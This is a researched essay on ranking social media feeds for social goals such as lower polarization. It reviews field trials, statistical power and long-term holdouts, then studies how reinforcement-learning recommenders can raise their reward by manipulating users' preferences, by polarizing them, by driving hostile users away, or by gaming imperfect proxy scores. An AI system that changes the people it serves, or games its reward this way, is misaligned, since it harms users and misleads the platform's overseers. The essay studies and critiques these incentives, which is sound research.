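Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers, so this is a very small shift. The polarization index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the American gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the change would undo two and a half years of widening. A person who started with a gap of 40 degrees would still have a gap of 38.5.

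The result is statistically fragile. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051 standard deviations, and the thermometer change is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also preregistered ten main outcomes, and the polarization result does not meet the p < 0.005 threshold that a simple correction for ten tests would require.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and this result would pass that test. The experience index is based on whether people said that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been upset by something, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

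Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. People can evidently feel a little warmer towards the other party without gaining empathy for it or changing their views on violence.

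### Differences between the rankers

The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
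| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

All five estimates for polarization have the same sign, but only two are significant on their own, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing five rankers. The trial also did not show that penalising toxic posts helped, because the two bridging rankers did not differ significantly from each other.

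The rankers' goals did not reliably predict their effects. The competition team behind Add News wanted to improve people's knowledge of public affairs, but the ranker had the largest estimated effect on polarization and no detectable effect on knowledge. Diverse Approval, which was designed to promote common ground between the parties, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. Its designers had not systematically checked the language model's predictions of what each party would like, so inaccurate scores may explain the result. Chance may also account for much of the difference between the two rankers. A platform that rewards predicted approval across parties therefore cannot assume that doing so will reduce polarization.

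Two of the five algorithms, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the worse experiences. Both insert posts from accounts the user does not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removes posts to make room. Stray and colleagues suspect that people missed posts they valued, or disliked negative news and challenges to their beliefs. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" algorithm did not clearly worsen people's experiences, so it is the most promising of the five to base a reward on.

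Knowledge of the news did not change overall, but it fell by 0.147 standard deviations among the roughly 38% of participants who did not lean Democratic. The researchers looked at several subgroups and many outcomes, so this could be a chance finding, but a platform would want to check it before giving everyone such a feed.

### Did engagement suffer?

Stray and colleagues report that participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These are changes of about −7%, −11% and +11% relative to the average use that the extension recorded. Total time on the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level.

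These figures probably do not describe all five rankers. They match the supplement's estimate for the two bridging rankers almost to the third decimal, whereas a plain average of the table's five rows gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and only +0.13 for X. This is probably because the method compares people who started re-ranking on the same date. The bridging rankers started in early September and the other three about a month later, when few people in the control group had a matching start date.

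From the rise in engagement on X, Stray and colleagues conclude that the platform's own ranking may not have been Pareto optimal, meaning that another order could have done better on both engagement and the social goal. This matters because people often assume that a platform's ranking already earns as much engagement as any ranking could, in which case pursuing any social goal would reduce engagement.

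The published figures don't rule out that the changes on X and Facebook came from differences between the groups that existed before re-ranking began. At that point, the people assigned to the five rankers spent 0.9 fewer minutes a day on X than the control group and 1.1 more on Facebook, though neither difference was significant. If recorded use then fell by a third in both groups, as people lost interest or removed the extension, the control group would lose more minutes on X and fewer on Facebook. The re-ranked group would appear to gain 0.3 minutes a day on X and lose about 0.4 on Facebook, even if the rankers had no effect. This would not explain the fall on Reddit.

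Extra time in the app may not benefit a platform, because people who have to scroll further to find a friend's post spend longer there but enjoy it less. On X, likes, shares and other recorded actions rose along with time under the two bridging rankers, which is evidence against that explanation. But the trial did not test whether more people kept returning over the following year.

### Less hostile politics on X

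*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) reports a shorter and more concentrated experiment. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. In the summer of 2024, participants saw their normal feed for three days and then a modified one for seven.

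A language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues had adapted from political science surveys. Posts expressing at least four of them counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. One experiment, with 727 people, moved these posts far down the feed. The other, with 529 people, added more of them from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

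| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.15 to +4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each confidence interval for warmth only just excludes zero, so neither result would be convincing alone. Together they are more persuasive, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted. Short surveys inside the feed found similar changes. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The team did not delete anything. Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern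 University's news site that they wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the trial. Calmer reactions in the moment are therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, though a designer might like to reward them because a platform can ask users about them within minutes.

The two effects are also oddly similar in size. Removing nine-tenths of hostile posts warmed people by about as much as adding a quarter more cooled them. If warmth fell in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the second change should have been about a quarter of the first, or roughly half a degree. The intervals include half a degree, so this may be noise. But a reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every hostile post relies on this proportion, which nobody has confirmed.

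Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or shares, but with so few participants, the study could have missed real effects. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, while people who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Both differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that hostile posts increase engagement, and a platform would care about much smaller changes.

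The 2.1 degrees in this experiment and the 1.5 degrees in Stray and colleagues' study measure different things, though Stray and colleagues treat the experiment as a near-replication of their own because the numbers are close. Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and part of the change came from people cooling towards their own side.

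### Why other experiments found nothing

The chronological-feed trial on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election was one of several large experiments that academics ran with Meta. Others reduced reshared posts, showed less content from sources that shared the user's politics, or removed political advertisements. None detected an effect on polarization, as Stray and colleagues recount, though the chronological feed did change how much political content people saw.

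*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* offers one reason why switching off a ranking might show so little effect. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment could compare the effects of switching the ranking on and off.

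Switching the ranked feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people became more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after the switch, so the chronological feed still contained their posts.

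This is useful evidence for reinforcement learning because the accounts users follow are part of their state, and the change in who they followed persisted after the ranking that caused it ended.

It does not explain the null results on polarization, however. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization or party identification, whichever way people switched. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, they suggest that opinions on current issues change faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

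A better explanation for the null results is that the changes didn't specifically target hostile posts. A chronological feed drops some hostile posts but lets in others from accounts the user follows. Sources that share the user's politics post holiday photographs as well as attacks, so changing how often those sources appear affects both. Piccardi's team selected posts by their content and removed nearly all the hostile ones. But targeting hostility can't be the only way to lower polarization, because Add News did so in the 2024 trial without removing any posts.

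The samples also differed. Piccardi's participants were all partisans with political feeds, and they were surveyed during a heated campaign while using X, the platform best known for politics. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before re-ranking began, the estimated fall in polarization shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 and was no longer significant. Much of the effect may therefore have come from X, but the two estimates are too close, given their uncertainty, to establish this.

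### How many people it takes to see a small effect

Some of the disagreement may come from effects that are too small for the studies to see. In a conventional experiment (5% significance, 80% power), the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.027, n is about 21,500, or 43,000 people in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

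Researchers can use fewer participants if they also survey people beforehand and compare the changes in their answers. This multiplies the required sample size, n, by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after. The table uses ρ = 0.9, which is high but conceivable for feelings about political parties.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, one survey | People per group, surveys before and after |
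|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 31,400 |

Stray and colleagues used earlier answers in this way, which let them detect an effect of 0.027 with 9,386 participants, many of whom skipped the later surveys. They were still somewhat lucky, because if the true effect is exactly 0.027, an identical trial would produce a significant result only about 61% of the time.

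Gauthier's experiment had about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the experiment could reliably detect only effects on polarization of about 0.07 standard deviations or more in this group, and about 0.04 or more in the larger group that started on the ranked feed. Both null results are therefore compatible with an effect as small as the one in the 2024 trial. The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they rule out large effects on polarization over a few weeks or months but not small ones.

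### Why attitudes cannot be the daily reward

A company with hundreds of millions of users could survey 43,000 of them to compare two finished rankers. But successive versions of a policy still being trained differ much less than a re-ranked feed differs from an ordinary one. If two versions differed by 0.01 standard deviations, comparing them would require surveying 314,000 people. If each comparison ran for three months to let the rankings take effect, a hundred in a row would take 25 years.

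Assigning credit to single posts is already hard when the reward is a return visit, and it would be harder if the reward came from surveys. Participants in the 2024 trial saw 196 million items, or about 21,000 each, and each person answered at most three main surveys.

Shorter surveys inside the feed would give faster feedback. Over ten days, Piccardi's participants each answered about 13 questions on their feelings towards the other party, and the effects on those answers were at least as large as in the survey afterwards. Stray and colleagues also tried weekly questions in the feed, but got too few answers to detect any effect. A platform could train a model to predict such answers, as some already do with "worth your time" surveys, and use the predictions as part of the reward, though it would then be relying on a proxy again.

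Ranking policies therefore have to train on proxies such as a hostility score, with attitude surveys as an occasional check. A team could train several policies on different proxies, freeze them, and test the best few against a control group for three or four months. If the hostility score improved but attitudes did not, the team would know to change the proxy before training again. The 2024 trial was in effect one round of this check on five hand-written rules. It cost more than $400,000, mostly to find participants, so a platform that already has users could do it for much less.

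### Effects between users

All these trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered among hundreds of millions of users. If a participant became less hostile and wrote kinder posts, mostly people outside the trial saw them. A launch to everyone would affect users both directly, by re-ranking their feeds, and indirectly, through any kinder posts that other users wrote as a result.

A trial that gives a new ranker to randomly chosen users can understate the effect of a full launch, because it misses the effect that spreads through friends. Suppose the ranker lowers a person's polarization by 0.027 directly, and by up to another 0.020 if all their friends have it too. In a small browser trial, almost no friends have it, so the measured effect is 0.027. If a platform instead gave the ranker to a random half of its users, about half of each person's friends would have it. Polarization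 would fall by 0.010 in the control group and 0.037 in the treated group, so the measured effect would still be 0.027. After a full launch, the effect would be 0.047.

Statisticians call this interference, because one person's treatment affects another's result. Stray and colleagues expect it to be favourable, since less polarized users tend to share posts that are less polarizing. The invented figures above are based on the same assumption, but interference could also be unfavourable, for instance if angry users posted more to make up for lost reach.

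To measure it, a platform can assign whole groups of connected users to the same ranker. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide to such experiments, note that browser extensions can't do this. It also takes far more people, because members of a group resemble each other and so provide less independent evidence. The required number is multiplied by

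1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the size of each group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between groups. With groups of 1,000 and an ICC of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, and the 21,500 people become 236,000.

People who post for a living would also respond if a whole platform re-ranked its feed, though a publisher has no reason to change its headlines for the 9,386 readers in a trial. Stray and colleagues think this response could matter more than the direct effect on readers, and cite evidence that publishers have adapted to earlier ranking changes. Their trial does not estimate this effect, and its benefit would depend on whether publishers wrote more constructive posts or only learned what the classifier rewards.

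### Phones and missing posts

Browser extensions do not reach phone apps, where most social media use takes place. The 2024 trial accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes on the three platforms, so the re-ranked feeds were a small part of what many of them saw. A ranker that also worked on phones might have a much larger effect, but the effect may not grow in proportion to exposure, so scaling up the trial's result would be a guess. The extension also would not detect it if a participant disliked the new feed on a laptop and switched to the phone.

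The extension can reorder only posts the platform has already chosen. If the platform chose them for engagement, even the mildest may be fairly heated, as the guide by Piccardi and colleagues points out. A policy inside the platform could search all of its posts. Three of the rankers in the 2024 trial got around this limit by collecting posts from lists of news outlets, politicians and other public accounts, but those posts don't include everything a user's friends have written.

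### Slow changes and long-term holdouts

Users take about three months to adjust to a new feed, according to an industry estimate that Stray and colleagues cite. They argue that their trial was long enough to measure the effect after users had adjusted. This argument is more convincing for the January survey than for the pre-election survey, when three of the rankers had been running for under four weeks on X and Reddit and for about one or two weeks on Facebook. The headline estimate combines both surveys.

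Some effects take longer to appear than any of these trials lasted. Facebook's early gain from removing quality scores later turned into a loss, which it detected only because it kept users with and without the scores in separate groups for two years.

A long-term holdout uses the same idea to check a launch. The platform gives the new policy to nearly everyone and keeps a small random group on the old one for a year or more. Because the group on the new policy is so large, the holdout needs only about half as many people as each group in an ordinary experiment. To detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations with a single survey, the holdout would need about 10,800 respondents. The platform can also track retention in its own records.

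Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because the policy keeps changing after launch. If the holdout looks better after a year, the cause may be the original design or something the policy learned later. Keeping a second group on a frozen copy of the launch-day policy would separate these two causes.

Holdouts also have weaknesses. People who leave the platform do not answer its surveys, so a policy that drove away its unhappiest users could seem to improve attitudes. Everyone in the holdout also reads posts by people and publishers who have adapted to the new policy. If a platform moves existing users back to an old ranking, they keep the accounts they followed under the new one, as Gauthier's participants did. To learn how a policy affects people who have never used another, the platform has to assign some new users to the holdout on the day they join.

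## Can the policy raise its reward by changing its users?

A ranking policy can earn more engagement by finding posts that suit its users. It can also raise its future reward by changing what users want or believe, which is called user tampering. This can arise without anyone programming it, because training in a Markov decision process favours actions that lead to states with higher rewards, and a user's tastes are part of the state.

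### Why planning ahead gives a reason to change people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an imaginary user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gives +100. If other posts give no reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore converts him, while one that counts only the present step does not. Over an endless series of steps with discount factor γ, converting him yields −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. A platform that trains for retention needs a γ much closer to 1.

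The paper also proves a more general result for a simple kind of model, in which a user can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could be without it, every optimal policy causes the switch once the horizon is long enough. A smaller gain requires a longer horizon.

A one-step learner has no incentive to change its users, because it never gives up a click today to earn more reward from them later. It can still change them by accident. If someone clicks on a football post, sees more football and grows fonder of it, their interests narrow even though the system was not optimizing for that. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that a one-step policy pushed users towards the same tastes as a reinforcement learning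 policy did, but less strongly.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, traces the problem with a causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what affects what. Arrows run from each recommendation to the user's opinions, from those opinions to the user's response to the next recommendation, and from that response to the reward. The system cannot observe the opinions. For example, two students may have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appeared in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will react differently to an article about national politics.

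Any recommender that learns from past clicks to increase future ones could learn to do so by changing users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits this possibility if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. Researchers can create such a world in a simulation, but not with real users.

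Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed five users 30 political posts each, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Based on research on social media, the simulation also made users more likely to click on posts from their own side after seeing one from the opposing side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

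The recommender learned its policy by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not do this with the centrist, whom the rule did not affect.

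A rough calculation shows why this increased the policy's reward. Suppose eight right-wing posts raise the strongly left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%.

Left-wing posts throughout: 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks

Eight right-wing posts, then 22 left-wing ones: 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

With only 14 posts in the session, the first plan would get 5.6 clicks and the second 5.3, so polarizing the user this way would no longer get more clicks.

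However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the learned policy earned a similar reward to a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had the best click rate. The crude policy would also have polarized the user slightly, since about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side. Even so, a policy with much less tampering seems to have been possible with little loss of engagement, but training repeatedly produced the policy with more tampering.

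Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most fixes proposed for a related problem, in which a system alters its own reward function, do not carry over to feeds. Those fixes require that the hidden quantity, here the user's opinions, has no effect on the recorded state. But a feed's recorded state includes clicks, which are useful because they depend on the user's opinions.

### Does a short horizon prevent it?

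The simplest remedy is to train the policy on one visit at a time. But in the example of feeds A and B, the one-step learner chose the feed that drove users away sooner. A short horizon can also encourage some kinds of harm. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so only a learner with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

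It is also hard to be sure that a learner has a short horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that is absent and one that is hidden, meaning that the learner behaves as if it weren't there. The paper tests this with a small game in which the learner can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, while defecting does neither. A true one-step learner always defects. Cooperating represents any choice to give up reward now for more later, such as using a few posts to change a user's tastes.

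Ordinary one-step training passed the test, but it often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher later, so the selection process copied them. Selection therefore favored long-term reward, even though the rewards were unchanged and each learner still optimized only for the present step.

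A one-step Q-learner also failed in three of five runs, without any selection. It averaged about 0 points per step in periods when it mostly cooperated and about −0.5 when it mostly defected. It credited this difference to its current action, although the benefit came from the previous one.

A platform that sets γ to 0 could bring back the longer horizon in a similar way if it tests several one-step rankers for a few weeks and keeps the one with the best final figures. This selection will favour a ranker that has made its users easier to please, and the engineers might never notice.

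Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendations, with users who grew more interested in whatever topic they saw and used the service more or less often depending on how well it suited them. Selection between recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests further and the mix of users faster. In a typical run, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. A system scored on the accuracy of its predictions can gain by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so their finding is that selection increased them, which happened only for recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

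Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. The remedy worked well in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Penalties for leaving a "natural" path

A platform could keep optimizing over a long horizon and penalize the policy for changing users' tastes. It would first have to predict how a new policy would change them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what earlier policies showed users and what those users chose. The model estimates each user's tastes and simulates how they would change under a policy that has never run.

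To decide which changes to penalize, the researchers compared the simulated users' tastes with two reference paths that they considered fairly safe. In one, the user's tastes never change. In the other, which they call natural, tastes develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations. The new reward for each chosen item added together its value to the user's current tastes, starting tastes, and natural tastes. The table shows the results for policies trained and tested with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

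| Policy | Value to current tastes (engagement) | Value to starting tastes | Value to natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning earned the most engagement by changing users to like things their earlier selves would not have valued. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary one-step policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that adopted reinforcement learning to increase engagement would have little reason to add the penalty. The one-step policy with a penalty did better than the ordinary one-step policy on all three measures, though the researchers call its behaviour somewhat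 arbitrary.

The penalty also has to be large enough. In the example of the left-wing user, the polarizing plan earns 17.3 clicks instead of 12, but with the user's starting tastes the same posts would earn only 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.40 = 9.6. Adding the two figures with equal weight gives 26.9 for the polarizing plan and 24 for the steady one, so the policy would still polarize the user. The steady plan scores higher only if the weight on starting tastes is above about 2.2.

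In practice, the platform would have only the model's estimates of people's tastes. For the unpenalized reinforcement learning policy, which most needed the penalty, the model estimated the value to users' natural tastes at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked this policy below the penalized one, but it missed most of the damage.

Choosing the natural path is a deeper difficulty. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the way tastes would develop if people could consider all available content and fully controlled their own development. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but a random sample of posts from a large platform would come mostly from the accounts that post most, including spammers. Users' starting tastes are not a neutral baseline either, because years of ranking by engagement may have shaped them.

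The penalty also applies to welcome changes. If a thoughtful post makes someone less hostile to the other party, that person has left the natural path, and the penalty lowers the policy's reward. A platform that combined this penalty with a reward for lower hostility would both reward and penalize the policy for the same change.

### Leaving the user's change out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the policy's incentive to change its users instead of penalising the changes. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to define a good outcome for. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. The policy can still affect people's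 beliefs, but doing so does not raise its reward.

For the left-wing user, this means counting clicks as if the chance of clicking on left-wing posts had stayed at 40%. The polarizing plan then gets 9.6 clicks and the steady plan 12, so the steady plan scores higher without any weight to tune. If something other than the policy's recommendations interested the user in a new subject, the policy could start from that interest and recommend more of it. A policy that relied on a frozen record of old tastes would fail to adjust to the change, a weakness Kasirzadeh and Evans point out in another proposal.

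Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Three versions of the default worked about equally well: fixed interests, a simple rule for how interests develop, and random recommendations. One simple simulation is weak evidence, but this result suggests that the choice of default may matter less here than it does for a penalty.

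The method depends on knowing how people would have responded if their beliefs had developed differently. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this without further assumptions, so the platform again needs a model of its users.

Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental change. In the same simulation, interests drifted even under random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the posts that most interest a user would also radicalize them. A policy with no incentive to radicalize the user would still do so by recommending those posts. The method is therefore safe only if people's beliefs can withstand influence that isn't meant to change them.

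### Which version of the user should judge?

All these remedies rely on some version of the user to judge whether a recommendation was good. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possibilities and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards converting Bob, once the horizon is long enough |
| The user at the end | Rewards turning the user into a more favourable judge |
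| The user at the start | Can lock in old views and work against a later change of mind |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| The user at each moment, if preferences stay on the natural path | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| The user now, with later effects ignored | Still allows clickbait |
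| One version that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| Every version the user could become, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks correspond to the first row. How well the third row protects users depends on what they already prefer when they join the platform. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist on the first day, a policy that serves his starting preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, it will try to restore that interest.

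A designer can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. Suppose Bob dislikes posts about running, sees one, takes up the sport and enjoys every later post about it. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would consider this change good for him. The designer has to judge the content of the change, and Bob may judge it differently before and after it happens.

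### Are real people this easy to move?

In all the simulations above, the researchers wrote the rules that let the policy change its users. Krueger and colleagues say that they designed their users to shift, and Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead reinforcement learning to do so. These studies show that standard training methods will raise reward by changing users when the users can be changed this way, but not how much a policy could change real people.

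*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of whether recommendations polarize users. It reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that resembled YouTube, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work with three experiments, describes the design. People began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos. Some saw mostly recommendations with the same slant as the video they had just watched, and others saw an equal mix of both sides. The slant of the recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they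 stayed, but barely changed their views on policy or their feelings about the parties.

This counts against the idea that a few partisan videos can set off rapid radicalization. It also suggests that the simulated left-wing user, whose habits change within one short session, is unusually easy to influence. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, whereas a feed can influence the same person for years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not address long-term exposure or people who may be especially susceptible, and that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

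The experiments also tested fixed rules, whereas a reinforcement learning policy would keep searching for whatever changes each user's behaviour. It might find something more effective than a partisan slant, such as the hostile posts in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

A policy could also raise its reward by changing only what users click on or whom they follow, without changing their politics. Gauthier and colleagues found lasting changes in whom X's users followed. X's ranking had not learned to cause these changes for the sake of later rewards, but a long-horizon learner could exploit changes like them. None of these studies shows a live feed tampering with its users in this sense, so the practical risk is uncertain, and a platform that trains over long horizons has good reason to measure how its users change.

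### Hostility falls when hostile people leave

Adding a social objective to the reward does not remove the problem, because the policy can also improve a social score by changing its users. The easiest way to do this may be to cause some of them to leave the platform.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and scores each person's hostility towards the other party from 0 to 100. If 900 users score 20 and 100 score 80, the average is 26. The table compares a real improvement with two cases in which users leave.

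| What happens | Remaining users | Average hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 26.0 |
| All 100 hostile users cool from 80 to 60 | 1,000 | 24.0 |
| Half of the hostile users leave | 950 | 23.2 |
| All of the hostile users leave | 900 | 20.0 |

Driving away 50 hostile people lowers average hostility more than making 100 people substantially less hostile, although it changes nobody's attitude. It is probably also easier, since the policy only has to show those 50 people dull posts until they leave. The remaining users may enjoy the platform more, but those who left may be hostile elsewhere.

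Including engagement in the reward only partly protects against this. If the platform counts average minutes per remaining user, and hostile users spend as long on it as everyone else, their departure doesn't change measured engagement. Suppose it instead counts total minutes, and everyone spends 30 minutes a day. Losing 50 of the original 1,000 users then lowers engagement by 1.5 minutes per original user, while average hostility falls by 2.84 points. The departure raises the combined reward if the designers treat a one-point drop in hostility as worth more than about 0.53 minutes per original user.

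The remedies above do not reliably stop a policy from raising its reward by changing who uses the service. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left users' loyalty out of the delicate part, because they considered it fair for a service to win loyalty by serving people well. Their method slowed the change in users' interests but had little or no effect on the changing mix of users. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using a simpler method for the part of a recommender that represents the user, and reinforcement learning only for the parts that represent other interests, such as those of creators or society. This would stop the user's part, which pursues engagement, from planning ahead, but the part that represents society could still raise its reward by driving hostile people away.

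Scores that rely on users' judgement have a related weakness. If people grow used to insults and stop reporting them, a system that measures harm by reports will record less harm. A reward for reducing affective polarization rises as much when the policy makes people colder towards their own side as when it makes them warmer towards the other.

Rewarding a recommender for changing users' attitudes also makes influencing them its purpose. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) trained recommenders on simulated users with rewards for shifting the users' political beliefs, including one agent meant to polarize them and another meant to depolarize them. Sparr did not claim that any platform does this now. But the same training can serve either goal, and a platform that rewards lower hostility among its users relies on the same ability to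 change them that makes tampering a concern.

The platform can partly solve the departure problem by fixing the group of users at the start and continuing to count those who leave at their last known score. In the example, the average then stays at 26 if half of the hostile users leave and falls to 24 if all 100 cool down, so only the real improvement raises the reward. A smaller loophole remains, because the policy could gain by losing people whose hostility is about to rise. To close it, the platform would also have to limit how many people leave relative to a long-term holdout, and check that limit separately for the most hostile users.

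## How can the reward be gamed, and what is amplified by accident?

A ranking policy can earn a high reward without serving the social objective, even if it doesn't change its users. This is called reward gaming, and it can be unintentional. A policy that picks the highest-scoring posts also picks posts that were mistakenly scored too high. If the reward leaves out something people care about, training will reduce it to increase what the reward does count. People who post also learn what earns reach and write more of it. These causes need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

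### Why top scores are partly error

Suppose a classifier scores each post as its true value plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 posts will then score about 4.6 on average, but its true value will average only about 2.3. The rest is error, because a post is more likely to come first if the classifier overrated it.

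The expected true value of the winning post is

3.24 / √(1 + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and 3.24 is the expected value of the best of 1,000 posts when there is no error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Score of the winning post | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
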